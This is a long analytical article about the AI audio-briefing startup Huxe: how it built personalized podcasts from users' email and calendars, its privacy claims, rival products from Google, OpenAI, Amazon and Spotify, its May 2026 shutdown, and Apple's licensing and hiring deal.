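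Huxe added web research where a program needed it, and a model wrote the script. Martin thought many similar apps failed because their makers saw the work as research followed by production. She said Huxe would also explore who Leo Laporte was, what he liked and what else he might like, then write for him as "an audience of one". The fact-checking she described to TWiT probably came between the research and the finished script, but she did not specify the order of these steps.

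NotebookLM had an easier task. By the time someone requested an Audio Overview, they had already chosen the sources and shown what interested them.

### From the script to the hosts' voices

Huxe sent the script to a commercial speech synthesis service. Martin said that making the voices good enough took a lot of work beyond choosing one and giving it the words. She did not say whether the same company supplied the language model and the voices. If different companies did, the one supplying the voices received every private detail that the hosts read aloud.

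When a listener interrupted, the app must have sent data the other way. The phone recorded the listener's question, and a model needed both the question and some of the script to answer it, because a request like "explain that again" is unclear without the script. Martin did not describe this part of the process, so it is unclear whether Huxe first converted the recording to text or used a model that accepts speech directly.

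### The context layer

Lorica asked Martin how an app that relied on outside models could get to know someone. He said a good companion could not clear its memory every time the user logged out. She answered that Huxe kept a context layer, its own store of facts about each user, and selected what to send to a model for each task.

This was necessary because a model that an app uses over the internet does not normally retain earlier requests. If a listener said in May that she no longer followed cycling, the model writing her briefing in June would have this information only if Huxe included it in the request. The same request might contain that day's appointments and three emails but omit her interest in architecture because it was irrelevant to that morning's program.

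Martin said Huxe passed along "as little as possible", and she acknowledged that technical limits would have prevented it from sending everything. Models accept a limited amount of text and usually take longer to process more of it. Model providers also charge by the token, and Martin agreed with Jeff Jarvis that tokens were Huxe's main cost. Huxe therefore had a financial reason to send less, which makes its promise easier to believe. But it still had to send quite a lot, because a model cannot summarize an email without receiving its contents.

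Keeping the memory separate from the models also made the models easy to replace. Martin told TWiT that moving to a different model took about a day and that Huxe had done it many times. She said nearly every model could be useful in a good product, although people often assumed that former Google employees would use only Google's.

Personalization made it harder for users to switch apps. Martin told O'Reilly that she had talked to ChatGPT a lot and had no way to move her data to another app. Someone whose habits Huxe had learned over months would have had the same problem.

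### Checking a flight without naming the passenger

Lorica said that before Huxe could warn him that his flight was late, it would have to tell an outside service about the flight. Martin replied that Huxe could look up the flight number without revealing his personal information.

Suppose Lorica's calendar says "Flight 482 to Denver, Thursday 6:10 p.m., seat 14A, code R7KQ2M, dinner with Dana". Huxe extracts the airline and flight number and adds the date, because airlines reuse flight numbers. It sends only those details to a flight-tracking service, which reports a 40-minute delay. Huxe matches the report to the calendar entry, and the hosts tell him his flight now leaves at 6:50.

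The request reveals to the service that a Huxe user is interested in flight 482 on Thursday, but not Lorica's name, seat, booking code or dinner plans. It also doesn't reveal whether the user is a passenger or is meeting one at the airport. A full airliner may carry well over a hundred people, so the request does not identify the user.

This depends on details that Martin did not discuss. If the phone contacted the service directly, it would reveal its IP address, which could help identify its owner. A request from Huxe's servers would reveal only the company's address. But if Huxe attached the same user number to every request, the service could list all the flights linked to that number, which could help identify the user because few people share the same travel history.

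Sending only the flight number also protects Lorica from just one of the companies involved. Huxe still reads the whole calendar entry, and the companies whose models generate the warning's text and audio learn that one of Huxe's users is taking that flight.

Martin said that Huxe could also report on weather and traffic without intruding on privacy. Her claim is reasonable for weather, which usually requires only a city. A useful traffic warning requires a starting point and a destination, which for a commuter are home and work. Together, the two addresses may identify someone even without a name. Huxe could have used a stretch of highway instead, but its warnings would have been less precise.

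### Why conversation was technically difficult

Most of the improvements Martin wanted from model makers concerned live conversation. In an ordinary program, software can prepare the next minute of audio while the current one plays. If the listener interrupts, that audio is no longer useful, and the listener has to wait while a model generates a reply.

The wait is longer if the answer requires new information. In tool calling, a model uses another program, such as a web search, and includes the result in its answer. For example, if it takes 0.3 seconds to recognize a question, 2 seconds to search, 0.5 seconds to begin writing an answer and 0.2 seconds to produce the first sound, and these steps happen one after another, the listener hears nothing for 3 seconds.

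Martin wanted tool calling to run at the same time as speech synthesis. In an invented example, the host could start speaking after 1 second and fill the next 2 seconds while a search finished. On TWiT, apparently imitating a host asked about Anthropic's prices, she said, "Okay, well, let me see. Let's check the show notes." A remark like that does not commit the host to an answer. If the host began with "Yes, it got cheaper" and the search showed otherwise, it would have to correct itself aloud.

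She hoped for a wider range of voices, languages and accents, which she said sounded basic but was "actually pretty hard". Huxe's App Store page listed English as the app's only language.

Lorica also suggested making models that run on a phone nearly as good as those in data centers. That would have helped privacy, because the phone could have turned email into audio without sending the email to a model company. Martin said that small models were improving, but that running a voice model on top of a language model got "a little bit hairy" and that most developers would go back to commercial models.

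She did not elaborate, but memory was probably one difficulty. A language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The voice model needs memory too, and running both would drain a commuter's phone battery. Huxe also supported iPhones from as far back as 2015, since its app required only iOS 15.1. The download was 92.5 megabytes, far too small to contain a language model of that size.

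### Promises about training and sharing

Martin said Huxe's approach to privacy came from NotebookLM, which had not trained on users' data. She said Huxe would not do so either, and that it chose outside models that did not train on what it sent them. She had also said, when discussing smart speakers, that Huxe listened only when the user turned it on. That promise covered the microphone and would not have stopped Huxe from reading email in advance.

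According to the Daily Perspective's *The App That Reads Your Inbox and Turns It Into a Podcast* (2026), an AI-generated article on a news site that has since closed, Huxe's privacy policy pledged not to sell personal data, including mail and calendar data from Google, or use it to train AI models. The policy allowed Huxe to share data with service providers under "strict data agreements", and to disclose it when the law required or to protect safety and rights. The article is weak evidence of the policy's exact wording because it is AI-generated, but its account of training agrees with Martin's, and Huxe needed outside providers to work.

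In October 2025, a blogger found that Huxe's Google Play listing said the app did not share user data with third parties. This is consistent with the policy if "third parties" excludes companies that process data on Huxe's behalf, a common distinction. But someone who read only the listing would probably not have guessed that another company's model might receive their emails.

A promise not to train on data does not prevent a model provider from storing requests for a time, perhaps to check for abuse. Lorica asked how much an outside model would retain, and Martin talked about training and Huxe's own storage but not about the providers' records. She also declined to tell TWiT which models Huxe used, so users could not look up the providers' terms, and the terms that applied might have changed each time Huxe switched models.

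Martin was also interested in recommendation models that learned only from one person's activity in the app. Streaming services often learn from people with similar tastes as well, which helps them make suggestions to new users. Martin admitted that doing without other people's data made it "a little harder for us to build something good", but thought people would not trust the app otherwise.

Taken literally, the policy's ban on training models on personal data would have ruled out even a recommendation model for a single user. Huxe could avoid training one by storing the user's preferences as facts in the context layer and giving them to a general model. Martin did not say whether Huxe ever built separate recommendation models.

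Martin had also thought about advertising. She told TWiT that if the app knew she bought a lot of cold brew, it could generate a spoken ad between two segments for a discount at the Blue Bottle coffee shop in Palo Alto. The advertiser would supply only the product details and Huxe would find the right listeners, so it would not have to sell anyone's data. Martin based the idea on what people listened to, but listening history would not show how much coffee someone buys. Email receipts might, but people who connected their email to hear about meetings might not have expected Huxe to use it for coffee ads. She called the idea "a little bit too forward in the future", and there is no sign that Huxe acted on it.

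The Daily Perspective advised readers to connect a secondary email account before trusting Huxe with their main one. That would have been safer but removed most of the reason to listen, since the briefing was useful only if it covered important mail.

### Whether Huxe kept personal data

Martin told TWiT that Huxe did not store email or calendar data. A few months earlier, she had told O'Reilly that it stored context about its users. Both statements can be true, since Huxe could have used an email in a briefing and then discarded it while keeping a note that the user liked cycling.

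The claim that Huxe kept no personal data comes from TWiT's *Can AI Curate Your Perfect Daily Briefing?*, an AI-written, human-edited summary of the interview. The summary broadened Martin's statement about email and calendar data to "personal data" in general. The Daily Perspective attributed the broader claim to Martin in almost the same words, so it probably copied the summary and does not count as separate confirmation.

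Other evidence also contradicts the broader version. In its App Store privacy label, Huxe said it might collect contact information, user content, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics, and link them to the user's identity. The label did not specify whether "user content" meant emails, spoken questions or text that people added to stations. When the app closed, the company promised to delete all user data, according to *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down* (2026), so it evidently held some.

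Huxe appears to have kept a profile of the user but not a copy of the inbox. Martin did not say whether the profile included facts taken from email. If it did, Huxe could have deleted a message from a cancer clinic but still stored the most sensitive part, that the user was having treatment. The scripts for finished briefings also repeated content from users' emails, and it is unknown how long Huxe kept those briefings.

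### The filter bubble

The profile could also have affected what a listener heard about the world. Lorica worried about filter bubbles because Huxe had no social component. It learned from one person and made programs for that person, with no friends to add something unexpected. He thought this could produce a more sophisticated bubble than existing feeds do.

Martin acknowledged the problem. "We've seen what these feeds can do to us," she said. But she thought selecting for relevance was "probably enough", and she expected to test this once Huxe offered more personalized information.

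Somebody still has to define relevance. Suppose a new report shows that accidents rose after a state loosened its safety rules. It belongs on the libertarian news station that Laporte found on Discord if relevant means about the subject, but the software may leave it out if relevant means likely to please this listener. Choosing between those definitions is an editorial decision, even if nobody at Huxe ever looks at the report.

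The controls Martin wanted to give listeners help only with stories they have already heard. A listener who never learns of the accident report cannot ask for more like it, and rejecting every unwelcome story may teach the app to stop offering them. Martin was right to want listeners' reasons as well, because skipping a story doesn't show whether they already knew it or disagreed with it, and the app should respond differently in each case.

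The editorial step she later described to TWiT partly addressed the problem by including different views on a subject when Huxe found them. It could balance a story in the program but could not restore one the software had left out. Looking for things a listener might like could also have introduced new subjects, but probably not ones the listener would dislike.

Martin told O'Reilly it would take time to work out where the system should "push back" against a listener's preferences. She did not say which preferences, and Huxe published no results from the test she had planned.

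## Similar products from larger companies, September 2025 to May 2026

When Huxe opened to everyone in September 2025, Google was already testing Daily Listen, a personalized audio program. This optional experiment in the Google app gave users a daily episode of up to five minutes on the subjects they followed. It drew on their searches and on Discover, Google's personalized article feed. In *Google testing audio version of Google Discover named Daily Listen*, Schwartz quotes a Google spokesperson who compared it to NotebookLM's Audio Overviews.

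Daily Listen reached US users on January 8, 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google Discover's new experimental Daily Listen feature*. Huxe's founders had announced only weeks earlier that they were leaving Google, so the company had probably been developing the feature while they still worked there. Daily Listen covered news and the listener's interests but not their mail or appointments. It showed links to related stories below the player, which Huxe lacked at its public release.

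### ChatGPT Pulse

Two days after Huxe's public release, OpenAI announced its own morning summary in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Each night, ChatGPT chose and researched subjects based on the user's past conversations, saved memories and feedback. In the morning it showed the results as illustrated cards, which the user could skim or open for more detail. The cards disappeared at the end of the day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question.

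People could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were both off by default, and ChatGPT might then draft a meeting agenda or suggest restaurants for a trip. Users could steer the next day's cards by tapping "curate" and typing a request, such as a focus on professional tennis. College students who tested Pulse told OpenAI that it became useful once they started making these requests, although it was meant to spare people from thinking of what to ask.

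OpenAI argued that a chatbot's help is limited by what people know to ask for, and Martin made the same argument for Huxe. But users read Pulse rather than listening to it, and at first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could get it, on their phones.

Times of AI's *The New ‘ChatGPT Pulse’ Looks Copied Straight From an Existing App* quotes a post on X in which Raiza Martin called the release of Pulse surprising but "really positive validation" and said it was "business as usual" at Huxe. Two weeks later she was a guest on the technology podcast ACCESS. In their description of the episode, *Building the Star Trek computer with Huxe's Raiza Martin* (2025), the hosts promised a discussion of "what it feels like to have your branding copied by ChatGPT". The accusation is theirs, and they did not specify which part of the branding they meant.

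There is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea for Pulse from Huxe. It could not have built Pulse in two days, though it could have seen Huxe during the invitation-only test that summer. Huxe advertised "your morning, minus the doomscroll", and OpenAI wrote that Pulse was not meant to keep people scrolling, but many companies make that promise. Google had also put a morning summary called Daily Hub on its Pixel 10 phones, so several companies were working on the idea at once.

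### The Washington Post's personal podcast

On December 10, 2025, The Washington Post announced Your Personal Podcast, an audio news briefing in its mobile app. The Post chose stories based on each listener's reading history, and listeners could change the topics, the length and the AI hosts. The paper planned to add a way for listeners to ask the hosts questions. Yahoo released a very similar product the same week.

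*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) describes how the Post made an episode. One language model turned a Post article into a short script, and a second model checked the script for accuracy. The software then joined the scripts, and a synthetic voice read them. The conditions for grounding were unusually good because the Post supplied all the source material.

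Even so, Post employees had found invented quotes, misattributed quotes and mispronounced names within 48 hours, Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* for the news site Semafor. The hosts also added commentary, sometimes presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's.

Tani's *‘Iterate through’* (2025) reports that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet the Post's standards in three rounds of internal tests before the release. In its review, the company concluded that more small changes to the models' instructions were unlikely to help much. Its product team recommended a release anyway, with a label warning listeners about errors.

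Those percentages are not rates of factual error. Testers could only pass or fail a script, and the Post had told them to fail it when in doubt, so an awkward phrase may have counted the same as a fabricated quote. It is also unclear whether a "script" meant one story or a whole episode. Suppose an episode had five stories and testers failed it if any of them was bad. If each story independently had a 20% chance of being bad, the chance that all five were good would be

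0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

and about 67% of episodes would fail. One bad story in five is still poor for a newspaper, but it is much better than two in three.

The Post's numbers therefore can't serve as an estimate for Huxe, which also had its own instructions and may have used different models. But the method was similar, and the Post's experience shows that a fact-checking step like the one Martin described can miss invented quotes even when all the sources are edited articles from one newspaper. Huxe also relied on web search, which could introduce more errors.

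Errors like some of the Post's could also occur in email summaries. For example, if a manager forwards a customer's complaint, a host could easily attribute the complaint to the manager. Such mistakes are less likely with calendar entries because the time, place and title are already in separate fields, which may be one reason IoT For All's reviewer preferred Huxe's calendar summaries.

The Post's journalists were also unusually able to notice mistakes because they knew the articles. So although Huxe's reviewers reported no fabricated quotes, this is weak evidence that there were none.

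### Google's briefing by email

Less than a week after the Post's announcement, Google released CC, a product much closer to Huxe's daily briefing. CC read a person's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive and every morning sent "Your Day Ahead," a summary of appointments, bills and other tasks (*Help boost your daily productivity with CC*, 2025).

The summary arrived as an email, so CC could include draft replies and calendar links that the user could act on immediately. Users could also reply with requests or things for CC to remember. CC was an early experiment with a waiting list, open only to adults in the United States and Canada, and Google gave priority to paying subscribers.

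### May 2026

Amazon, Google and Spotify all announced related products in May 2026. Spotify was first, releasing a tool called Save to Spotify on May 7, as PPC Land's *Spotify lets AI agents save personal podcasts directly to your library* reported. People who used AI agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex on a computer could have the agent gather material, produce an audio program and save it privately to Spotify. The tool was for people comfortable installing software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so it probably took few listeners from Huxe.

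Alexa Podcasts was far easier to use. Amazon began releasing it in the United States on May 18, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI*. It came with Alexa+, the company's AI assistant, which was free for Prime members and cost others $19.99 a month. The user named a topic aloud, and Alexa outlined the episode. After the user made any changes to its length or direction, Alexa took a few minutes to generate a recording with AI hosts.

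This was very similar to a DeepCast. Huxe started playing sooner, but Amazon's preview let people correct a vague request before listening to the result. The Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers had also agreed to supply Amazon with news. Amazon wrote that it was still considering personalized news briefings and programs based on a customer's own documents.

At its I/O conference that month, Google introduced Daily Brief, a successor to CC inside its Gemini app. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes it as a "skimmable" morning summary of urgent Gmail messages and calendar events, with suggested next steps. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States and later made it free there.

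Google also announced Gemini Spark, an agent that could work in the background. One suggested use was watching a parent's inbox for messages from a child's school and sending both parents a daily digest of deadlines. The school station that a father had made on Huxe, which had so pleased Martin, did almost the same job.

Spotify announced two more products, Personal Podcasts and Studio by Spotify Labs, at its investor day on May 21, the day Huxe announced that it was closing. It described them in *Create, Control, and Personalize Your Listening Across Every Moment* and an accompanying post. Personal Podcasts would turn a listener's typed request into a private episode based on general knowledge and the listener's taste in audio. The listener could add documents or links, choose a voice and schedule new episodes daily or weekly. Studio, a separate desktop app, could also read a calendar, inbox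 and notes with the user's permission. Spotify's example was a daily program for a road trip through Italy that used the traveler's bookings and recommended a place for dinner.

Spotify had not yet released Personal Podcasts when *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down* described the feature as released. Spotify planned to start offering it to Premium subscribers in the United States the following month, and to give selected users a preview of Studio in the coming weeks. Huxe's listeners may have read about Personal Podcasts before their app stopped working on May 28, but they could not yet switch to it.

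### How the products compared

The table shows what each company had announced by the end of May 2026. "Updates a topic" means the product could add new material on the same subject without a new request each time.

| Product | Form | Reads email and calendar | Makes audio on request | Updates a topic | Lets the user interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxe | Audio | Yes | Yes | Whenever there was news | Yes, by voice |
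| Google Daily Listen | Audio | No | No | Daily | Not announced |
| ChatGPT Pulse | Written cards | Optional | No | Daily | Follow-up questions in chat |
| Google CC | Email | Yes | No | Not announced | Replies by email |
| Alexa Podcasts | Audio | No | Yes | Not announced | Changes before recording |
| Gemini Daily Brief | Written | Yes | No | Not announced | Follow-up questions in chat |
| Spotify Personal Podcasts | Audio | No | Yes | Daily or weekly | Not announced |
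| Studio by Spotify Labs | Audio | Optional | Yes | On a schedule | Not announced |

Like Huxe, CC and Daily Brief produced personal briefings, as did Pulse for people who connected their accounts, but all three delivered them as text. Alexa Podcasts and Spotify's Personal Podcasts could make a podcast from a prompt, as Huxe did, but didn't use the listener's inbox. Only Studio offered both personal briefings and prompted podcasts in audio, and it was not yet available.

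Google had made Audio Overviews famous, but it chose text for its email briefings. It did not say why, though text has practical advantages. A reader can quickly skip a shop's promotion or tap a link to pay a bill. A Huxe host could mention that a client was waiting for an answer, but the listener still had to open the email and write one. OpenAI later retired Pulse in favor of scheduled tasks, which users set up in ChatGPT. It explained in its help article *ChatGPT Pulse* that unprompted help was most useful when it was personalized, "action-oriented" and easy to steer.

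People can't read while driving, so Huxe kept an advantage on the commute, but a written summary was a serious alternative at home in the morning.

### What the larger companies already had

Nico argues that the large platforms already had the accounts, the data and years of users' trust, while Huxe had to persuade people to install a new app and give it access to their inboxes. This is broadly right, but the advantage differed between companies.

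Google was in the best position to offer a daily briefing because it already stored its users' email and calendars. People with Gmail accounts still had to sign up for CC, as Google Labs' *Get ahead of your day with CC* explains, and Daily Brief was also optional. But signing up didn't give another company access to users' email, whereas Huxe's users had to trust both a startup and its model providers. OpenAI and Spotify had to ask for access to email, as Huxe did, but they already had records of a person's conversations or listening, which could make the first set of cards or program more relevant.

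An installed app was perhaps an even greater advantage. By May 2026, more than 900 million people used Gemini each month. If only one in a thousand had tried Daily Brief, that would have been 900,000 people, about 31 times the number of Android installations Huxe had by late December. Most Gemini users could not get Daily Brief at first, but Google did not have to attract them again when it expanded the service. Tani doubted that many people would open a particular app for personalized podcasts, especially with so many ordinary podcasts available. The comment was about the Post, whose app at least already had news readers.

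Spotify already had listeners, and it could offer them personal programs alongside their music and podcasts on more than 2,000 kinds of devices. It could also charge for the audio, while Huxe was free. Spotify planned to include a fixed number of monthly credits with Premium and sell additional ones, which suggests that even a company of its size did not want to generate unlimited programs for free.

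Google removed Daily Hub from the Pixel 10 after poor user feedback, according to Android Authority, and OpenAI's Pulse did not last either. But Google could try again with CC and Daily Brief, and OpenAI could move daily summaries to another part of ChatGPT. Huxe had no other product to keep its users while it tried something else.

Huxe had some features its rivals lacked. Until it closed, it was the only available product in the table that gave spoken briefings from users' email and calendar and let them interrupt by voice. Its live stations were not tied to a daily or weekly schedule, and listeners could choose the sources. It also worked with Outlook, while Google's briefings relied on Google accounts and Pulse started with Gmail and Google Calendar.

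How much these advantages mattered depends on how people used the app. Interruption was the hardest feature to copy well, but Martin had said that new users mostly just listened. The spoken briefing was more popular, and Google already had the inbox and the technology to read a summary of it aloud. Two other startups were still trying to build an audience for learning by audio: Oboe, from the co-founders of the podcasting company Anchor, and Sun, backed by a program of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

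## The May 2026 shutdown and Apple's agreement with Huxe

On May 21, 2026, Huxe announced that it was closing and removed its app from Apple's and Google's stores. In a notice on its website, Huxe (2026) said that people who had already installed the app could use it until 10 a.m. Pacific time on May 28. After that, the app would stay on their phones, but its features would stop working and it would no longer play audio. The company would delete all user data on May 29.

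Huxe had been open to everyone for eight months when it shut down. It closed late enough in the day that users in most of the United States could get one last morning briefing.

Huxe wrote that the team was "moving on to new things" and would stop developing the product, but it did not give a reason. It thanked users for their suggestions and for telling their friends. Customers received an email with the same wording, according to *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down*. The notice did not mention Apple or a replacement for the app.

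Huxe also offered no way to save stations or export the profile it had built of each listener. Martin had complained a year earlier that she could not move the information ChatGPT had about her to another app, and Huxe's users now had the same problem. The father with the station about his child's school could describe it again to another product, but he would lose any corrections he had made over the months.

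### What the deletion covered

Huxe promised to delete user data "securely and permanently" from its own systems. That should have included the context layer and any finished briefings.

The promise did not cover any requests kept by the companies that supplied Huxe's language models and voices. The notice also did not remind users to disconnect their email and calendar accounts. Deleting the access tokens would have ended Huxe's access anyway, but users who wanted to be certain could revoke it in their Google or Microsoft settings.

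No outside source has confirmed that Huxe deleted the data on time. If it did, the records were gone 11 days before Apple reported its agreement with Huxe to the European Commission. News reports of the agreement do not suggest that any user data went to Apple.

### What Apple agreed to

The agreement became public on October 9, 2026, more than four months after the app closed, when the Commission included Huxe in its list of acquisitions by large technology platforms. Rechsteiner (2026) explained in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»*, written for the Swiss site macprime, that Apple received a non-exclusive license to the startup's intellectual property and the right to offer jobs to certain Huxe employees.

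Apple could have tried to recruit Huxe's staff without an agreement, but having one meant it could deal with the team as a group, and Huxe would have less reason to complain that engineers had taken its ideas or code with them. The agreement gave Apple the right to make offers, which staff could decline, so it does not prove that anyone joined Apple.

A non-exclusive license lets Apple use the technology while Huxe keeps it and can license it to others. The public descriptions do not list what the license covers. Because Huxe relied on other companies' models, its own technology was probably the software around them, such as the context layer, the steps that researched and checked a script, and the system for interrupting the hosts. Apple probably did not get a language model or a voice model from the deal.

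### Why this was not a purchase

Apple licensed Huxe's technology, though some headlines described the deal as a purchase. *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (AppleInsider, 2026), for example, states in its summary that Apple bought the technology and might also be hiring the staff. *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers* (Levytam, 2026) more accurately describes job offers and a license "rather than an outright acquisition". The app had stopped working by the time Apple signed the deal or soon afterward.

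Under the agreement, Huxe's shareholders still own the company, which holds the intellectual property but has no product and may have no staff. If Apple had bought Huxe, it would have taken on the company's contracts and debts along with its technology, and paid its shareholders. Instead, any license fee would go to Huxe, which could pay its debts and pass the rest on to its investors. It is not known whether Apple paid a fee or whether investors recovered their $4.6 million.

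Mendes, who reported the deal for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, called it an acqui-hire. It fits the usual meaning of the term, a deal made mainly to recruit a company's staff, with or without buying the company.

Scott (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology From Personalized Podcast Startup Huxe*, argues that large companies hire a startup's team and license its technology to avoid the antitrust scrutiny that a purchase might attract. This motive is plausible for big deals but probably does not explain this one, because EU merger review depends mainly on the companies' revenue and Huxe had a free app with no advertising. Apple could probably have bought the whole company without the European Commission's approval.

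A simpler explanation is that Apple did not want the rest of the company. Huxe was closing its app and deleting its users' data, so there was little to buy except its technology. By hiring and licensing instead, Apple also avoided responsibility for the past conduct of a business that had read people's email.

### Why Apple had to report it

Apple reported the agreement because of Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law for large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 14, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)*, requires a gatekeeper to inform the Commission of any intended "concentration" in which the target provides digital services or enables the collection of data. This requirement applies even to deals too small for an ordinary merger review.

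In EU merger law, a concentration is a merger or a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. Job offers and a non-exclusive license do not obviously meet that definition. But a startup's staff and technology can make up most of its business, so a company that gets both may gain much of what it would have gained by buying the startup. Apple may have decided that the Huxe deal met the definition, or it may have reported the deal as a precaution.

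Apple had handled similar deals this way before. By late May 2025, it had told the Commission that it had acquired staff and assets from TrueMeeting, which made digital avatars, and agreed to hire employees from WhyLabs, an AI-monitoring company, according to *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025).

A report under Article 14 helps regulators notice deals they would otherwise miss, and national competition authorities can use the information to ask the Commission to examine one. The report is not a request for permission, so Huxe's appearance on the list does not mean that the Commission approved the agreement or had concerns about it. The list may have added to the confusion in the headlines because it is called a list of acquisitions but includes deals in which Apple did not buy a company.

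### The date of June 9

News reports differ on what happened on June 9, 2026. According to Scott and Rechsteiner, Apple informed the Commission that day. Bergmann's article for the German site Apfelpage, *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (2026), dates the agreement to that day.

The European Commission's publication rules support the first version. The Commission says in its answers to questions about the DMA that it aims to publish a summary of each deal "not earlier than four months after receipt of the information". The Huxe deal became news on October 9, exactly four months after June 9. If Apple had sent its report later than June 9, the Commission would have published the summary too early under its rule.

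The wait was similar for Apple's deal with Animato, a startup that made virtual avatars. Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple*, dates the filing to January 2026, and it became public in May.

June 9 could also be the date of the agreement, but only if Apple signed and reported it the same day. Article 14 requires the report to come after the parties conclude an agreement and before they carry it out. So Apple and Huxe must have had an agreement by June 9, and Apple should not have begun hiring people under it before then.

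The rule does not establish how much earlier they signed. It could have been that morning, or before Huxe told its users it was closing.

### Competition as a reason for closing

Competition was an obvious explanation for the shutdown, because Amazon, Google and Spotify all announced related products that month. The news report on the shutdown and Scott both place Huxe's announcement a day after Spotify's, but both came on May 21.

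Spotify's announcement probably did not cause the closure by itself. The founders would have had to see it, decide to shut down, and prepare and publish a timetable within hours. Spotify had not yet released the feature, so it could not have taken any listeners from Huxe. Huxe had also survived OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Pulse the previous September.

Longer-term competition is a better explanation. As Nico argued, the large platforms had advantages that Huxe lacked, and even if Huxe had lost few listeners to them, its founders could have concluded that growth would become harder.

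But new Android installations had already slowed sharply by late December 2025, so the products announced in May could not have caused the slowdown. Pulse might have contributed, though at first only people with OpenAI's most expensive subscription could use it, and Google had released its email briefing, CC, only days earlier. More likely, attention from the public release had faded and too few new people were hearing about the app. The iPhone version may have done better.

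### Money as a reason for closing

Huxe had raised $4.6 million and had no known revenue. It paid for language models and voices whenever someone used the app, so its costs grew with its audience.

Whether the company was running out of cash is harder to judge, because it did not publish its spending or the size of its staff. An invented example shows how much depends on the cost of the audio. Suppose Huxe had six employees who cost $250,000 each per year. In the 17 months from its founding to its closure, they would have cost about $2.1 million, leaving $2.5 million for everything else. Suppose also that 20,000 people listened every day after the public release, which is probably generous for an app with 29,000 Android installations by late December. If each listener cost five cents a day, eight months of audio would cost

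20,000 listeners × $0.05 × 240 days = $240,000,

and Huxe would have closed with over $2 million left. If each listener cost 50 cents a day, the bill would be $2.4 million and the money would be nearly gone.

The people who used Huxe most could have cost the most to serve. At a cent per minute, a five-minute briefing costs five cents. Someone who kept the app on for four hours while working, as some of Martin's users apparently did, would cost $2.40 a day, or about $50 over a month of workdays. A subscription could have covered this, but there is no evidence that Huxe ever charged for the app.

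A startup can also close while it still has money. If the founders expected to need more within a year, they would have had to persuade investors that a free app with slowing Android installations could compete with Google and Spotify. There is no public record of Huxe trying and failing to raise more. Its well-known investors might have helped it raise money, but it would still have needed a plan to make money.

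Lack of money is therefore a plausible reason for the shutdown, especially if that means Huxe had no clear source of future funding. The evidence does not show that it had already run out of money.

### A planned move to Apple

The agreement with Apple suggests that the founders may instead have closed the app because they had arranged to work elsewhere. Only 19 days passed between Huxe's announcement on May 21 and Apple's report to the Commission on June 9. Scott takes this as a sign that talks were well advanced before the app closed.

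That is a reasonable inference. The two companies had to agree on which employees Apple could approach, what the license covered and probably a price, and Apple had to prepare a report for the Commission. Huxe's statement that "the team" was moving on also fits a plan for several people to leave together. Products often disappear after deals like this. Apple's purchase of Kuzu, a database startup, led to the removal of Kuzu's website. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition* describes this as common for companies Apple buys.

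But Apple and Huxe could have started and finished negotiations in 19 days. Huxe was small, and Apple had already made several agreements of the same kind, so its lawyers had earlier ones to work from. Someone at Apple could have read the closing notice on May 21 and called the founders. "New things" might also have meant different jobs for different people.

Even if the talks began before May 21, they might have resulted from the decision to close. Founders who have decided to stop often look for a company that will hire their employees and pay something for the technology. In that case, the deal would explain what happened to the team but not why the app closed. Neither company has said publicly whether the talks or the decision came first.

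The founders had already dropped their business chatbot while customers were asking to try it, and they might have done the same with the audio app. But the chatbot was at an early stage, whereas by 2026 Huxe had spent about a year developing the audio app in public and had asked people to make it part of their mornings.

The weak growth and lack of revenue seem more important than any single announcement by a competitor. They would have given the founders a reason to shut Huxe down, and the prospect of jobs at Apple, if the founders had it by then, would have made that decision easier. This is an inference, because the founders have not given their own account.

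### Apple's other AI deals

Mendes counts Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related deal that Apple disclosed in 2026. The others varied greatly in size. In January, Apple confirmed that it had bought Q.ai, an Israeli audio AI startup, reportedly for almost $2 billion. That price would make it Apple's second-largest acquisition, after its $3 billion purchase of the headphone maker Beats in 2014.

The following month, MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026) described a much smaller deal involving invrs.io. Its founder, Schubert, used AI to help design optical components and had joined Apple. The Commission's list also revealed that deal.

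The Animato deal in May was the closest match to Huxe's. Animato was best known for Call Annie, an app for practicing languages in video calls with AI tutors, which had already shut down. Mendes's *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* quotes the Commission's full summary of the deal, which gives Apple the right to hire "certain employees" and a non-exclusive license to Animato's intellectual property. Apple also acquired Animato's patent applications. Reports on Huxe do not mention any patents, perhaps because the startup had not applied for them.

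Mendes lists earlier deals of this type with PromptAI, WhyLabs, Mayday Labs and TrueMeeting. ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications* also describes a growing number of deals in which Apple gets hiring rights along with licenses or patents instead of buying the whole company.

This pattern makes the wording of the Huxe agreement weaker evidence of what Apple wanted. Apple also obtained a non-exclusive license from Animato, so the license may be a routine part of such deals rather than a sign that Apple planned to use Huxe's software. Even if Apple only wanted the people, a license would let them apply what they had learned at Huxe with less risk of a dispute over who owned it. The phrase "certain employees" is equally standard and does not indicate whether Apple wanted two people or the whole team.

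### Who went to Apple, and why

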